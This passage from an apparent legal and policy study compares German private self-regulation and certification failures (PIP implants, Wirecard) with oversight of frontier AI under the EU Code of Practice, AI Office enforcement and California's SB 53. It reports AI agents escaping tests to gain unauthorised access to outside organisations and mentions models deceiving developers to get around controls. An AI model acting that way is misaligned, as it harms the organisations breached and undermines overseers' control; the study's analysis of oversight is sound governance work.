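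In February 2017, on a referral from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the European Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or to examine devices or business records. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, the certifier must take every step necessary to find out. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, among others. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent certifier.

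Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the German court saw no warning signs that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland had no duty to look at the invoices without such signs, yet it was unlikely to find any unless it looked. The court may have read the directive correctly, but its ruling shows how easily a dishonest company could pass an audit.

Liability came up again in a public health insurer's suit to recover the cost of removing women's implants. In February 2020 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the German rules on certification protect patients individually, so a certifier that culpably breaks them can owe a patient damages in tort even without a contract. The court left open whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties and sent the case back for the lower court to examine this. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

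EU legislators later added the duty that the judges had not found in the old directive. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

### Why one arrangement lasted

| | Who paid | Who chose the checker | What the checker saw | What the state could do |
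|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Youth media bodies** | Many providers together | The provider, among four recognised bodies | The film or website itself | Overrule decisions, set conditions, withdraw recognition |
| **Accounting panel** | Listed companies, through a levy | Nobody, as there was only one panel | What the company handed over | Take over a case under certain conditions |
| **TÜV Rheinland at PIP** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Documents and announced visits | Withdraw the certifier's approval |

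Financial dependence does not fully explain these failures. A manufacturer that pays its certifier can switch to another, and EY depended on Wirecard for fees. But the accounting panel also failed, although it had secure funding and clients that could not switch to a competitor. Independent funding removes a reason to overlook problems, but it does not provide the staff or legal powers needed to investigate them.

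Visibility is a better explanation. Parents, journalists and the KJM can watch a film that the FSF has approved, so a bad decision soon attracts complaints. Nobody outside Wirecard could see whether its money was in the bank, and no patient could tell which silicone was in her implant. In both cases, the private checker was the only outsider with a chance to find out, and it relied on what the company chose to show it.

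Responsibility was also unclear in the accounting case. The FSM has a week to open proceedings, after which the KJM knows that it may act. The accounting panel had no comparable deadline, so BaFin could wait for the panel while the panel waited for KPMG.

Luck and subject matter also affected the outcomes. A film broadcast two hours too early rarely does irreversible harm, and no youth protection body has faced a company determined to forge its evidence. Three cases are too few to prove which feature was decisive, and the KJM might have done no better than BaFin with Wirecard.

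Frontier AI falls somewhere between the film and the silicone in how easily outsiders can detect failures. Anyone can ask a released model dangerous questions and publish its answers. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or easily notice a lapse like the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. The most dangerous failures are likely to be hard for outsiders to detect, as the silicone was.

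### Reviews that the company commissions

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. It covers voluntary reviews and leaves aside whether the framework is good enough. When the paper was written, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews.

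They describe three levels of ambition, and a company can mix them. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| **Evidence** | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, system logs and tests |
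| **Yardstick** | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| **Published** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| **If the company fails** | No delay to any project | Some delays until a few key areas comply | Some delays until a broader set of key areas complies |
| **Timing** | When the company wishes | Every year | Every year |

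A control turns a vague promise into something a reviewer can check. For example, if a company promises that its argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release, the reviewer could check whether two employees are assigned to monitor that argument and whether staff review the main threats every quarter. This is an improvement, but a company can meet both requirements while its argument is wrong.

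Reviewers usually test a random selection of controls. If a company has 100 controls and five don't work, a reviewer who tests ten at random has about a 58 per cent chance of missing all five. Random checks help estimate how orderly a company is in general, but every review needs to test the controls that could prevent a catastrophe.

The minimalist review would offer the public very little. A reviewer who sees only charts and minutes learns only how the company intends to behave, much as TÜV Rheinland learned how PIP intended to make implants. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence provides limited assurance and that a company could schedule occasional reviews for times when it expects to do well. They still think the minimalist and more ambitious versions are realistic for a leading company's first attempt. A minimalist review might be worthwhile as practice, but it would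 give the state no reason to relax its oversight.

At every level the company selects the reviewer and pays for the work. Homewood and colleagues recognise that an auditor may be generous to keep a large client. They rely on reputation to limit this risk, and they advise companies to choose a reviewer who sells them no other services. This advice could rule out some of the AI evaluators they recommend as partners, if those evaluators also test the company's models for a fee.

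They rate the Big Four highly for reputation and cite research that found collusion and fraud less likely with such firms. But EY audited Wirecard for about a decade before it refused to approve the accounts, and in 2023 the German audit regulator fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. KPMG, another Big Four firm, exposed more in six months because Wirecard had asked it to investigate specific allegations and KPMG insisted on proof. This suggests that a reviewer's instructions may matter more than its reputation.

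Giving reviewers access to evidence creates risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon's cloud business who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. A stolen AI model could do far more damage. To reduce such risks, Homewood and colleagues recommend logging every file a reviewer opens, splitting duties among reviewers, and showing the most sensitive documents only in secure rooms. These precautions cost money, but they weaken the argument that secrecy makes a thorough review impossible.

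A company may face no consequences for a bad review. Even if it has agreed to delay certain projects until it complies in key areas, it could decide for itself which of the reviewer's findings to accept. No authority has recognised the reviewer, so none can withdraw recognition. A legislature that treated a favourable review as proof of safety would be relying on a reviewer it had neither chosen nor supervised.

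### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a bigger role for the state. A legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators, each of which would write its own safety standards. AI companies could choose whether to join a regulator, which would certify those that met its standards and audit them once a year.

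A certified company would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for wrongfully caused harm) when someone else misuses its model. If a fraudster used the model to empty a pensioner's account, for example, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the company. The protection would not apply if the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover harm from the company's own use of its models, such as a model escaping from an internal test and defrauding people.

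Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue the telephone company over a swindler's call. He thinks courts are badly suited to setting safety standards for something with so many uses, and he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. Several private regulators could try different methods, including AI tools not yet invented, and companies would compare their cost and quality.

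Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball would discourage this by making them share the consequences. If a regulator ignored one company's violations and a disaster followed, the commission could withdraw the regulator's licence, and every company it oversaw would lose its protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a regulator known for being lax.

This is clever, but it works only if companies believe the commission would withdraw the licence. Ball himself calls withdrawal "a blunt instrument". It would expose careful companies along with the guilty one, perhaps several of the country's most valuable firms on the same day, so the commission would face enormous pressure to find excuses not to act. A company might also calculate that a disaster is unlikely in any given year, while the savings from a cheap and lenient regulator are certain.

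The KJM has gentler options, since it can reverse a single decision or attach a condition to a body's recognition. Ball's commission could investigate both the private regulators and the companies they certify, which would help it discover problems early. But he doesn't want it to have broad rulemaking powers, because he fears political interference. He also doesn't describe a way for it to overrule a single certificate.

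Ball's proposal does poorly on selection because the company chooses its private regulator and can switch. Ball expects these regulators to compete on cost, so the companies would presumably also pay them. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland in the same way. He suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would address personal conflicts of interest, but not the regulator's incentive to keep its customers.

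Joining a private body would be voluntary under Ball's plan, as it is in German youth protection. A German website that does not join must still obey the treaty, which the KJM enforces directly, but an AI company that stayed out would face only existing law, chiefly the risk of lawsuits. If a catastrophe killed thousands of people, lawsuits might come too late, and the damages might exceed what the company could pay.

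German lawyers would also ask how Ball's certificate affects third parties, because it would take compensation claims away from victims who never agreed to the arrangement. FSF approval of a film protects the station from the regulator without removing anyone's claim. By analogy with the Haina judgment on the private forensic hospital, a private body whose decisions have such effects might hold conferred power, and the state would then have to supervise it closely. Ball mentions a milder version, in which the protection ends above a certain number of deaths or $500 million in property damage. This would be easier to defend because it would restore liability for the disasters that matter most here.

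### What a German legislature would need to require

It is settled law that the state must supervise private parties on which it confers public power. Most other demands on AI reviewers follow only by analogy or are lessons from past failures. They apply when the state attaches legal consequences to a review. They are addressed to the legislature, so companies and reviewers would have no duty to meet them until it passed a statute.

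The youth media rule requiring funding from many providers would not work well for frontier AI, because the industry is so small that a few companies could supply most of a reviewer's income. A levy like the accounting panel's would be safer. The authority could collect it, assign reviewers from a list of those it had recognised, and rotate them every few years. Reviewers would also need more funding than the panel had, because one with fifteen employees could not examine several frontier developers at once.

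The PIP rulings show that reviewers should have a duty to compare records from different sources even when nothing looks wrong. Reviewers could have checked the number of implants sold against the amount of approved gel bought. A reviewer of an AI company could likewise compare a model's total number of conversations with the number screened by its safety classifier, which might have exposed the gap at Anthropic much sooner. The reviewer would have to collect the logs directly, because a dishonest company could alter a summary as easily as Wirecard's staff forged bank documents.

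A statute should also specify when the authority takes over from a reviewer. It might give the reviewer a few days to respond to a serious warning before the authority could examine the model itself. If the authority sees an urgent danger, it should be free to examine the model sooner, without first proving that the reviewer has failed.

Finally, the legislature would have to decide which of a reviewer's judgements deserve deference. An authority could accept a reasonable view on how often staff need security training, even if it would have preferred another. Reviewers may also disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed the capability threshold for biological weapons, as METR and Anthropic did about automated research, but a mistake about biological weapons could kill many people. The states excluded Holocaust denial and child pornography from the private bodies' margin of judgement,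 and a legislature could do the same for decisions on catastrophic risk. The reviewer would then supply evidence and an opinion, and the authority would decide.

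## The European Code of Practice measured against the doctrine

The European Commission's AI Office, not a German authority, supervises frontier models sold in Europe. It does so under the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that covers general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

German constitutional doctrine does not bind the EU. Where EU law leaves member states no choice, the Federal Constitutional Court generally applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the Basic Law, so this section uses the doctrine only for comparison. EU law contains similar ideas. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature, much like the essential-matters rule. In its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the European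 Court of Justice held that a European authority may not hand wide discretionary powers to private bodies.

### From a legal duty to a company's framework

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The article contains no figure or formula for how much risk a provider may accept. Article 56 leaves the details to a code, which requires each company to write a framework.

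| Step | Who acts | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The EU legislature | Binds every provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Code | Experts appointed by the AI Office | Explains how providers can meet the duty |
| Signature | Each provider, if it wishes | Commits the provider to the code |
| Adequacy assessment | The Commission, advised by the member states' AI Board | Lets providers use the code as evidence of compliance |
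| Framework | Each signatory | Sets capability thresholds and safeguards for its own models |
| Enforcement | The AI Office | Checks compliance and can lead to fines |

This is regulated self-regulation in Schulz and Held's sense, and it comes closest to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies are under considerable pressure to sign. A company that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, must show that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories, and non-signatories can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

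Article 55 still sets the binding duty. A signatory that breaks a promise in the code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance. Keeping every promise does not conclusively prove compliance either, because the Commission can still examine the individual case.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the member states and the European Parliament each drafted some, but neither proposed a code of practice. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without sanctions. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the final text. The negotiations were closed and left no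 public record, so the informal paper is the likely but unproven source of the idea.

The phrase describes the far end of Buck-Heeb's scale of state pressure, although it sounds contradictory. The final Act is stricter than the three governments had asked for, because a statutory duty and fines back the code. Without them, the code would have resembled the German banks' unenforceable promise of an account for every citizen.

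### How thirteen experts wrote the code

The Act allowed nine months for drafting the Code. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, before the Act entered into force, and received 427 submissions in a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting.

Thirteen unpaid experts wrote the Code. Most were computer scientists or AI governance researchers, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and universities in Canada. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

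AI companies had better access than everyone else. The experts held special workshops for them, while other participants could submit written comments, ask for private meetings, and attend four large meetings at which few could speak. Article 56 supports this difference, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics may "support the process". Providers have to follow the rules and know the technology best, which is a reason to give them more access, but this also gives the most influence to the participants who gain from weaker duties.

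The participants never voted, and the thirteen experts could, and sometimes did, adopt rules that most participants opposed. European standards bodies, like DIN, work by consensus instead. Companies still had a strong bargaining position, because a code that nobody signed would have been useless.

Twenty-six companies signed soon afterwards, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board published their finding that the code was adequate.

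A law professor who co-chaired the group on copyright later judged the code's legitimacy fairly solid, because companies, independent experts, the Commission and the member states all supported it. But the professor found it unclear who is accountable for the result. The experts controlled the drafting, the companies decided whether to sign, and the public bodies decided whether to approve the code. The experts also had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting for five years without the AI Office's permission, so outsiders will find it hard to learn who asked for which change until July 2030.

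### What signatories promise about safety

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risk over a model's whole life. The framework sets "systemic risk tiers", the code's term for capability thresholds, and explains which safeguards each tier requires. If the risk is unacceptable by the signatory's own criteria, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or withdrawing the model.

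Every signatory has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disagreed about whether to track manipulation, and the code has now settled that question from outside the companies.

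Companies send the AI Office their complete framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. They also send a report on each model by the time of release, with limited exceptions. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details.

**Who is responsible.** According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company has to assign four kinds of responsibility and describe the allocation in its framework: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. In a large company, these might fall to a board committee, senior executives, a chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, respectively. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information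 and computing power. These requirements address the area in which Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice.

A signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluators. The evaluators examine the model, and the code does not generally require the kind of compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe.

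How demanding all this is depends heavily on the company's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 40 and fails at 30. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so the model would score 70 per cent. A company that counts refusals as failures would report 30 per cent for the same model. If the threshold were 50 per cent, only OpenAI would have to add safeguards. OpenAI made the cautious choice and partly disclosed it, but presented it in the system card as if it were purely technical.

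Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make such judgements. Companies would have to match each decision to a point on the list and give reasons, but could still decide as they liked. This would make frameworks much easier to compare, but it would not satisfy the German doctrine, under which a public authority should also be able to reject a bad choice.

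### Is the code law?

A German DIN standard is not law, but the European Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements.

In the leading case, James Elliott Construction sued the supplier of crushed rock it had used to build a youth centre in Dublin, where the floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such material. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could do so because the standard was "part of EU law". A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and publication of the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal had given it legal effects.

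The court built on this in 2024, when it ruled for two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission had refused because of the standards bodies' copyright. The court's reason was that people must be able to find out what the law is.

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Martin Ebers applied this line of cases to the third draft of the code. He expected the Commission to approve the code by an implementing act, a binding measure that gives effect to a law but may not add to it. In his view, the approved code would create a presumption of conformity and so become part of EU law. It would then need a proper legal procedure, but he found none. Detailed rules govern how standards bodies work, whereas Article 56 contains very little on how to draft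 a code.

Ebers also objected to the experts' additions, especially the requirement for outside evaluation before release. The Act expressly requires testing, but not by outsiders. He argued that a code meant to explain the Act should not rewrite it for political reasons, but he did not claim that the requirement itself was unreasonable.

Part of this criticism goes too far. One of the Act's recitals, the explanations at the start of an EU law, mentions "independent external testing" where appropriate, so the experts had some basis in the Act. Members of the European Parliament met the drafters during every round, which weakens Ebers's further complaint that Parliament had no meaningful input. He was more accurate about the member states, which could not keep up with the pace and played a minor role.

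The co-chair agrees with Ebers that the code is part of EU law, but for a different reason and with a weaker effect. In the co-chair's view, the finding of adequacy gave the code legal effect without an implementing act. A signatory can use the code to help show that it complies, but is not presumed to comply.

In July 2026 the EU legislature largely settled this disagreement. The European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, states in its recitals that codes of practice have only limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The meaning of that term had been unclear. *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, describes a code with general validity as binding. The co-chair thought such a code would become the only accepted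 way of showing compliance, even for companies that had not signed. On either reading, general validity would have resembled the German minister's extension of a collective agreement to outsiders.

Under the new wording, the Commission itself assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It must take the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion and publish its assessment.

The change weakens the charge of overreach, because the Commission can no longer impose the experts' additions on companies that reject them. It also makes the analogy with the Irish case less certain, because the judges in that case relied partly on the presumption. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the code's status. Whatever it decides, a company that wants an easy relationship with its regulator has good reason to treat the code as binding.

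### The AI Office's powers and its first cases

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code. It can also require a company to change its practices. If its tests reveal a serious systemic risk, it can demand stronger safeguards, and it can restrict a model or have it taken off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

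Regulation 2026/1744 left these powers over models unchanged but extended the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which are products built on a model, such as chatbots. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office is now generally the only authority that supervises the company's duties for the system. It may copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties. It may also enter business premises, but only in the EU, and much of the evidence about frontier models is in California.

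The first test came almost immediately. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The talks came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that the office sent the questions because it thought the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

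The Commission plans to open formal proceedings, which could begin in December, but the decision may slip into January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model reached the systems of three companies during a security test, but the reported plans do not include Google.

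Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend once a model leaves its test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research.

Their argument has a clear basis in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, which does not describe an escape well.

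The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which expressly covers risks that arise from a model's development. Companies are supposed to do much of the required testing before release. If the exemption covered everything before release, a provider could assess its model carelessly until it went on sale. The exemption also cannot protect tests of a model that was already on the market. The case for the exemption is stronger when a company never intends to sell the model, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the exemption extends.

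### What is left to German authorities

Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a German authority cannot fine OpenAI for a poor framework or order Anthropic to change a capability threshold. A German law requiring a licence for each new model would probably conflict with EU law, because the Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole market.

Germany keeps more power over how people use AI. When a German employer uses another company's chatbot to select job applicants, a German authority supervises the employer, even if the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer. National authorities also remain responsible for several kinds of system, including those in critical infrastructure and many used by the police. In its bill to implement the Act, the German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications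 and energy, as the main authority.

If that agency has good grounds to suspect that a developer's system breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give reasons if it will not. That is a long wait if the danger is real. A national authority can also ask the Commission to act on a model, but the four-month deadline does not apply to those requests.

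German officials may also have to help with inspections, with police support if necessary. Where German law requires a judge's permission to search an office, the judge may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor disproportionate, but cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

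Germany still has a duty to protect even though the EU enforces the rules. The government can press for stricter rules through its vote on new EU legislation and its seat on the AI Board. It can prosecute people who misuse a model, and it remains responsible for national security. It could also build a public laboratory whose findings would strengthen a request for EU action. It is unclear how much of this the Basic Law requires, because German courts review the duty to protect so lightly.

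### How the code meets the doctrine's demands

The EU does best on residual responsibility. The AI Office has the right to information that the Haina judgment required for supervisors, and the Commission must regularly monitor whether the code achieves its aims. Regulation 2026/1744 also promises the AI Office adequate resources, although these depend on the EU budget. Its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

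Under Article 56(9), which the 2026 amendments left in place, the Commission can also replace a code with its own common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. This is similar to the Australian regulators' power to replace a failing industry code. The provision was written with the first assessment in mind, but its wording probably also covers a later finding that the code has stopped working.

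This supervision can miss failures that have not yet hurt anyone. The duty to report serious incidents depends largely on harm such as deaths or damage to property. Anthropic might not have had to report that its bioweapon classifiers were off for months if nobody misused the model in that time. The AI Office could have asked for the logs, but would first have needed a reason to.

The EU falls well short on essential decisions. By analogy with Kalkar, the legislature should at least decide how safe a model must be, even if it leaves the details to an authority. Article 55 requires testing methods that reflect the state of the art but sets no comparable standard for safeguards. The experts who drafted the code did not fill this gap, since the code lets each company define its own tiers and criteria. The company therefore in effect decides how much risk people in Europe have to accept, unless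 the AI Office finds that its framework fails to meet Article 55. Because the AI Office has this power, the arrangement is not quite a dynamic reference to the company's framework.

Kalkar allowed open wording, but for a technology that needed a licence. The AI Act requires no approval before release, so a company can put a model on the market while the AI Office is still reading its report.

The code has better democratic credentials than its unusual drafting suggests. The thirteen unelected experts only prepared the text, and the Commission and the member states' representatives then judged it adequate. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can force it to resign. The Commission also had more influence on the text than the German minister has on a collective agreement, because its AI Office worked with the experts throughout.

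The frameworks benefit less from this because the Commission assessed the code, not each company's thresholds. No public body adopts the text that determines when safeguards begin. This matters because companies use the frameworks to set the acceptable risk as well as the technical methods.

The code is weakest on procedure. Companies have a right to be heard before the AI Office acts against them, and the Court of Justice can review their fines. The public could comment on the code but has no say in a company's framework. Under the code, the company that wanted to check answers about dangerous biology only after sending them would explain the change to the AI Office, which might receive the new version up to five business days after the company had confirmed it. The company would not have to consult the biologist or the teacher, who might never hear of the change.

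They would also struggle to get into court. The Act gives companies that build on a model an express right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but gives ordinary people no such right. Someone who wants to challenge an EU measure addressed to others must usually show that it concerns them individually, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In March 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a climate case brought by families from several countries because they could not show this, and a person who fears an epidemic would fail for the same reason. The Federal Constitutional Court had been more generous on this point in its climate order a day earlier.

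Companies select the outside evaluators who test their models, much as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, and will usually pay them. The AI Office does not license these evaluators, so it cannot withdraw approval if they do poor work. But it does not have to defer to their conclusions and can appoint its own experts. It also does not have to wait for a private reviewer to finish, whereas BaFin believed it did in the Wirecard case.

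Much now depends on how the AI Office uses this freedom. The escapes became public in the summer, the formal questions came by October, and the first proceedings may not begin until January. The accounting panel was slower with Wirecard, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models in the meantime.

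## California, Washington and London measured against the doctrine

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the AI Office has questioned, are both headquartered in San Francisco. American rules therefore apply to them first, and can cover models that never enter the European market. German constitutional law does not bind American or British lawmakers, so failing a German test does not make a scheme unlawful there. Both countries have their own ways of dealing with private rule-making, some surprisingly close to the German ones.

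### How American and British law treat private rules

A 1935 American statute let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, fix working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck this down, partly because it gave private competitors power over an unwilling minority. Four years later the court upheld a revised coal law, under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The German wage decision of 1977 rests on a similar idea. American federal agencies also avoid dynamic references, so when an agency borrows a private standard in a regulation, only the edition it approved becomes binding.

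The biggest difference is in the state's duty to protect. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had left a boy with a violent father, who then beat him into permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence. An American who fears an AI catastrophe therefore lacks even the weak constitutional complaint that a German could try. American law relies more on lawsuits for damages.

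In Britain, Parliament can leave as much to private bodies as it likes, but the courts may still review what those bodies do. In the *Datafin* case of 1987, the Court of Appeal agreed to review decisions of the Takeover Panel, a private body without statutory powers that policed company takeovers, because it did a public job with the state's support. British workplace safety law has something like a presumption clause. An employer that ignores an officially approved code must prove that it met its legal duty in another way.

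### How California's SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model is highly capable. Most duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These limits are easy to apply, but they could miss a dangerous model that comes from a small company or was trained more efficiently. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepted that smaller developers might one day pose a catastrophic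 risk and that it might then need to pass further laws.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, protection of the model's weights and risks from models used only inside the company. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

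The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. But it did not decide what likelihood of such an incident is acceptable, or how good a safeguard must be.

SB 53 comes very close to a dynamic reference to the company's own framework. If a company promises to check every answer about dangerous biology before sending it and fails to do so, California's attorney general can sue. But the company can also rewrite the promise, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. A company that switched to a weaker check on 1 May could wait until 31 May to tell the public and release its new model the next day.

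Other law would therefore have to set the level of safety. In California that is mainly negligence liability, which applies after damage has occurred. The legislature openly stated that it intended to increase transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. By analogy with Kalkar, it still left an essential decision to the companies.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Without an injury, a model's behaviour generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows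 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. No one was injured, so California might have had no right to a report. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which cites assessments that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for months, which would probably not count as an incident either, but it could violate the Act if the company's framework had promised those classifiers.

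SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But it does not let the office test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary, so it falls short of the right to information in the Haina judgment.

In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. The EU allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual turnover, so a developer with turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. A single Californian penalty would affect such a developer mainly by damaging its reputation.

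SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. California does better than Germany on this point because a large developer that breaks its published framework also breaks the law, which gives employees a violation to report. Neither SB 53 nor the German whistleblower law recognises a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient of these reports.

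### California's first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a long study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the law as a response to uncertainty, since a legislature may entrench bad rules if it acts too early or leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to produce evidence that public bodies can check and legislators can use in later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes.

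The year's events support part of this argument. Many of the dangers were hypothetical when California passed the law, but models have since exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude, however, that California needs to strengthen evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat basic matters, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be, as choices California still has to make. So far, the state has relied on companies' claims more than it has verified them.

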